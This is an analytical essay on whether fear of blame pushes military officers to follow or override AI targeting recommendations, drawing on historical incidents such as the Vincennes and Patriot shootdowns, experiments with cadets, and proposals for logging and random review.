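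Suppose an officer expects 80 units of blame for killing civilians and 20 for letting an enemy escape. To minimize her expected blame, as in the radiologist example, she would decline a recommended strike if she thought the recommendation more than 20% likely to be wrong. But she would strike despite a warning only if she thought the warning more than 80% likely to be wrong. Fear of blame would make her cautious about killing civilians, so she would override the system more readily when it recommended a strike than when it warned against one.

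Declining a strike may often be the safer choice for an officer's career. Civilians killed in a strike are visible at once, while an enemy who escapes may do damage weeks later and somewhere else, and people may not connect it with her decision. The omission effect should also make people more lenient about a strike she declined than about one she ordered.

An officer has more reason to fear blame for holding fire when the threat is close and her own side would suffer the losses. In May 1987 the frigate USS *Stark* did not fire on an approaching Iraqi jet, which hit it with two missiles and killed 37 sailors. The Navy reprimanded the captain and the officer in charge of the ship's weapons at the time, and both left the service. Neither had rejected a computer's recommendation to fire, but any officer in the Persian Gulf could see that two men had been punished after holding fire.

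Filler thinks restraint can also be a moral failing. If AI could reasonably reduce civilian harm or protect friendly forces, a commander who chooses a slower or less discriminating human process accepts harm she could have avoided. He writes about commanders who decline to use AI at all, but the argument extends to one who uses it and then ignores its output.

### The rejected option stays on file

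A commander who chose between two paper plans could throw away the one he rejected. Filler points out that AI systems can keep detailed records of the information considered and the options rejected, which he welcomes because investigators need this evidence to hold commanders to account. If an officer overrides a system that turns out to be right, an investigator can find the recommendation she rejected, when it appeared and how long she looked at it.

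The same log can also count against an officer who followed the system, for example by showing that she approved a strike after a few seconds. It can help an officer who overrode the system if it shows a long run of false alarms that week. But it usually won't include her reason for overriding unless she had time to enter one, so an investigator would have a full record of the system's output but would have to rely on her memory for her reason.

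Logs would deter officers more from overriding the system than from following it if investigators read them mainly after failed overrides, but a declined strike often leaves nothing to investigate. If nobody learns that the target was a commander on his way to an attack, nobody will read the log and see that the system's recommendation was correct.

### Commanders without a settled standard

A malpractice jury has a standard of care to apply, but a 2026 article in The Cove, the Australian Army's site for professional discussion, argues that Australian commanders have no comparable standard for AI recommendations. Australia's defence AI policy of March 2026 sets out principles such as lawfulness and proportionate controls, but published doctrine does not yet explain how they apply when a commander has seconds to decide.

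The article describes a hypothetical strike recommendation that arrives at 2:47 in the morning. An ally built the model, and an allied intelligence cell that the commander has never met tracked the target for 16 hours. The system gives a confidence score of 0.94. The commander has 90 seconds to decide, including 30 for the legal officer's advice. No procedure covers whether the ally's standard or the commander's own applies, so the commander has to ask. The strike goes well, and the commander thinks about it for six months afterward.

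The law judges an officer by the reasonable commander test, but nobody has settled how much such a commander would rely on a machine she cannot inspect. This uncertainty could make an officer more or less likely to follow the system. She might follow it because a confidence score is the easiest thing to cite afterwards, even though a score of 0.94 means a 94% chance of being right only if someone has checked the scores against real results. Or she might decline because she cannot tell what would count as enough checking.

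The article suggests procedures that units could try in the meantime. A second person would have to agree to riskier strikes that AI has recommended. The legal officer would answer five questions, beginning with whether the target is lawful on evidence independent of the AI, and the unit would file a record for later review. These steps all add work to approving a strike, whereas New Jersey's bail law adds work to overriding the algorithm. An Australian officer would therefore find it easier to reject the AI's recommendation than to accept it, at least when it recommended a strike. The article ends by reminding officers that they can refuse.

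### The *Vincennes* and the Patriot batteries

Two much-discussed accidents look like a natural comparison, since one crew went against correct information and others relied on wrong information.

On 3 July 1988, a little over a year after the attack on the *Stark*, the US cruiser *Vincennes* shot down Iran Air Flight 655 while fighting Iranian gunboats, killing all 290 people on board. Kahn and colleagues describe this as algorithm aversion. In their account, the ship's Aegis combat system correctly identified the aircraft as a civilian airliner, but the crew rejected its output under extreme stress.

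The Navy's inquiry, led by Rear Admiral William Fogarty, found that Aegis had recorded the plane climbing and transmitting a civilian code, while members of the crew reported that it was descending and linked it with a military code. But the crew was responsible for identifying each aircraft, and they had marked this one as a presumed enemy. They seem to have misread correct data during a fight, and the captain acted on what they told him. This is quite different from a person considering a recommendation and rejecting it.

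The tapes also show that a log can overturn what witnesses remember. Several sailors remembered the plane descending, and their accounts might have been accepted without the recording.

Yet the log did not lead to punishment. Fogarty recommended no disciplinary action. General George Crist, who led US Central Command, wanted a letter of censure for the officer coordinating the ship's air defences, but Defense Secretary Frank Carlucci rejected it. The captain, Will Rogers, kept his command until the following year and later received a medal for his service in that post.

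In the 2003 invasion of Iraq, US Patriot air-defence batteries shot down two friendly aircraft. On 23 March, one battery's system classified a returning British Tornado as a missile that homes in on radar, and its crew fired, killing both airmen. On 2 April, the Patriot system misclassified a US Navy F/A-18 as a ballistic missile, and the pilot died. A British board of inquiry into the first case found that the crew had about a minute to decide and the US Army had trained them to react quickly and trust the system. The criteria for recognising radar-homing missiles were also too broad. In 2005 the US Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, said the batteries had operated largely automatically and called for more human involvement.

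No published finding appears to record a punishment for either Patriot crew. The British board had no authority over American soldiers, and its purpose was to find causes.

The *Vincennes* and Patriot cases give no sign that the military punishes people more for going against a correct system than for relying on a wrong one. But they are weak evidence, because they differ in many ways besides the system's output. The *Vincennes* killed foreign civilians, while the Patriots killed allied and American airmen. In all three shootdowns, the crews also believed they were defending themselves or the forces around them, and a service that wants its crews to fire in time has a reason to be lenient when they fire by mistake.

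The US attack that killed 42 people at a hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, in October 2015 comes closer to a real override. According to General John Campbell, the US commander there, the crew of a gunship entered the coordinates of a building that the Taliban had reportedly seized, but the aircraft was too far away for its sensors to be accurate, and they pointed to an open field. The crew then picked out the nearest large building that fitted the description, which was a hospital run by Médecins Sans Frontières. When the aircraft returned to its original orbit, the system pointed to the right building, but the crew stayed with the one they had chosen by eye.

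The military court-martialled nobody but disciplined 16 people, with punishments that included removal from command and letters of reprimand. These were harsher than anything that followed the *Vincennes* or Patriot shootdowns. But the crew had also taken off without a full briefing, and a headquarters that had the hospital on its list of protected sites failed to stop the attack. Some of the 16 were not on the aircraft, so the punishments can't all have been for disregarding the coordinates.

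In September 1983 an early-warning system reported five American missiles on their way, and the Soviet officer Stanislav Petrov correctly judged that the system was wrong. His superiors gave him no reward and reprimanded him for not keeping his log up to date.

### How cadets and officers treat a machine's advice

Most experimental results suggest that officers tend not to defer to software. If they did, fear of blame would hardly be needed to explain their compliance.

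Kahn and colleagues compared 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, with 702 university-educated civilians aged 25 or under from nine countries. Participants had seven or ten seconds to identify an aircraft as friendly or enemy by the shape of its wings and tail. They then saw a recommendation from an AI or a human analyst and could change their answer. The cadets changed it in 14% of cases and the civilians in 23%. Elsewhere the paper gives lower rates, 6.5% and 11.6%, but the ratio between them is similar.

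The cadets had less reason to change their answers because they had identified 77% of the aircraft correctly in practice rounds, compared with 52% for the civilians, who barely did better than guessing. But the cadets were still better at resisting bad advice after the researchers adjusted for practice scores. The researchers' statistical model predicts that when the AI was wrong in the easier rounds, 8.3% of cadets and 18.2% of civilians would switch to its answer.

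Kahn and colleagues also report that both groups rejected correct AI advice in about 45% of the easier rounds. I would be cautious about taking this as evidence that cadets override quite freely, because the count seems to include rounds in which a cadet had agreed with the AI from the start and had nothing to reject. The cadets' figure is a share of 516 rounds, which is close to the total of about 524 expected from 236 cadets facing five easier rounds each, with AI advice in four of nine conditions.

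Australian cadets paid even less attention to AI. In *Do AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems Improve Ethical Choices on the Battlefield?*, Dobos, Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues had 81 cadets watch filmed scenes and decide whether to shoot a stranger who might be carrying a rifle, a camera or a phone. Some clips had AI-style labels on the objects, and some of those labels were wrong. Neither correct nor incorrect labels made a detectable difference. The researchers think the cadets relied on what they could see for themselves. A staff officer reviewing a list of names that software has compiled from intercepted calls has no comparable scene to check.

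Another experiment, reported in *Influence of AI behavior on human moral decisions*, did find that input from an aggressive or a conservative AI shifted participants' choices in morally difficult situations. Participants also reported feeling less responsible when working with either AI. Someone who feels less responsible after following a machine may defer to it to avoid guilt, even if she expects no one else to blame her.

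The largest study, *Black Box Warfare* (2026), reports two experiments in which 2,015 serving members of the Israeli military used a close replica of a real AI targeting system. Participants showed algorithm aversion, most strongly when a strike would cause high collateral damage. Explanations of the AI's output reduced this aversion.

This does not rule out the idea that fear makes officers comply, even though they should fear blame most when many civilians could die. Refusing a strike is the cautious choice in that situation, so personnel who feared blame for killing civilians would have behaved the same way as those who distrusted the machine or cared about the civilians.

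The result also seems inconsistent with reports from Gaza. As The Cove recounts, unnamed Israeli intelligence officers told journalists in 2024 that operators approved targets from a system called Lavender after about 20 seconds. The Israeli military rejected that account and described Lavender as a database that helps analysts cross-check intelligence. One commenter on *AI for Military Support* (Schneier, 2026), a blog post about the experiments, wondered whether the participants had been more careful because researchers were watching. Pressure to approve many targets quickly could also make people behave differently in a war.

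Lushenko surveyed a more senior group, officers at the US Army and Naval War Colleges, from whom the services will choose generals and admirals. Each officer read nine descriptions of an AI-enabled technology in a hypothetical war and rated how much they trusted it. The highest level of civilian deaths lowered trust by 0.31 on a scale from 0 to 1, more than anything else he varied. The highest precision raised trust by 0.11, and full autonomy lowered it by 0.09.

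In *Trust but Verify*, his account of the survey for the Modern War Institute, Lushenko writes that it had nearly 100 usable responses and that the officers do not represent the US military as a whole. He later asked almost 500 officer cadets at other American universities the same questions, and they were more willing than the senior officers to work with AI. They also accepted less accurate systems, particularly when these contributed most to the mission. A cautious commander may therefore find that her junior staff are more willing than she is to accept a system's recommendation.

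None of these experiments put anyone's career at stake. The West Point cadets earned a bonus worth 0.1% of their course marks for finishing the survey, whether or not they identified the aircraft correctly. The studies test whether people trust a machine, but an officer can distrust a machine completely and still follow it because she fears the consequences of overriding it. The findings do make it seem less likely that officers would defer without outside pressure, such as a superior who wants more targets by morning.

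### Remedies that could carry over

Mock jurors were more lenient toward a radiologist when she had read the scan on her own before seeing the software's result, and when they knew the software's error rates. Armed forces could adopt both practices, though neither suits every kind of decision.

An analyst planning a strike for next week could study the images and record her judgement before the system displays its own. If she then overrode the system, an investigator would have proof that she had studied the images. This will not work for a Patriot crew with a minute to decide, or when the software found a target where nobody would otherwise have looked. In the second case, the system could at least show her the evidence before its label and confidence score.

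Answering before seeing the advice may reduce accuracy, because people who have committed themselves to an answer can be slow to give it up. Participants in the aircraft experiment all had to answer first, and they seldom changed their minds. No version of the experiment showed the advice first, so we can't tell how much the order mattered. The legal officer's question about evidence independent of the AI is quicker and might produce some of the same proof, but nobody has tested whether it reduces blame.

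Error rates are harder to record in war than in a hospital. Filler gives the example of an algorithm trained in cities that flags ordinary civilian behaviour in the countryside as hostile. The enemy will also change its behaviour once it learns what the system looks for. False negatives are hard to count because an enemy whom the system overlooked and nobody struck goes unrecorded.

As with the brain scans, most of an accurate system's alarms can be false, especially if real threats are rare. If 10 of 1,000 aircraft are hostile and the system classifies 95% of both hostile and friendly aircraft correctly, roughly five in six of its alarms will be false. An investigator who has read only that the system is 95% accurate will think an officer reckless for doubting it. The file should give the share of alarms that are false (the false discovery rate) in conditions like hers, for the version of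 the software she was using.

Future officers do seem to respond to information about how thoroughly an adviser has been tested. The West Point cadets changed their answers in 8.5% of cases when they read that their adviser had been tested extensively, and in 4.6% when they read that it was still being tested.

A third remedy, which the mock-juror studies did not test, is to review followed advice as strictly as overrides. Suppose a unit receives 200 recommendations, follows 190 and overrides 10. If it reviews every override but only the four followed recommendations that ended badly, an officer is certain to be reviewed for overriding but has only about a 2% chance of being reviewed for following. That gives officers a reason to follow the system even if every reviewer is fair. Reviewing 20 of the 200 decisions at random would give both choices a 10% chance of review.

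The Australian proposal would not quite achieve this, because it calls for a review after a strike that AI recommended. It would miss strikes that officers declined and might miss those they ordered against a warning. A random sample of decisions would include both, along with decisions that turned out well, and reviewers could read each file before learning the result. Devitt suggests that researchers ask operators about responsibility when reconstructing how those operators made critical decisions. Interviewers could also ask an officer whether she had followed a recommendation she doubted and, if so, whom she had been worried about. She is more likely to answer honestly if the interviewer has no say in her promotion.
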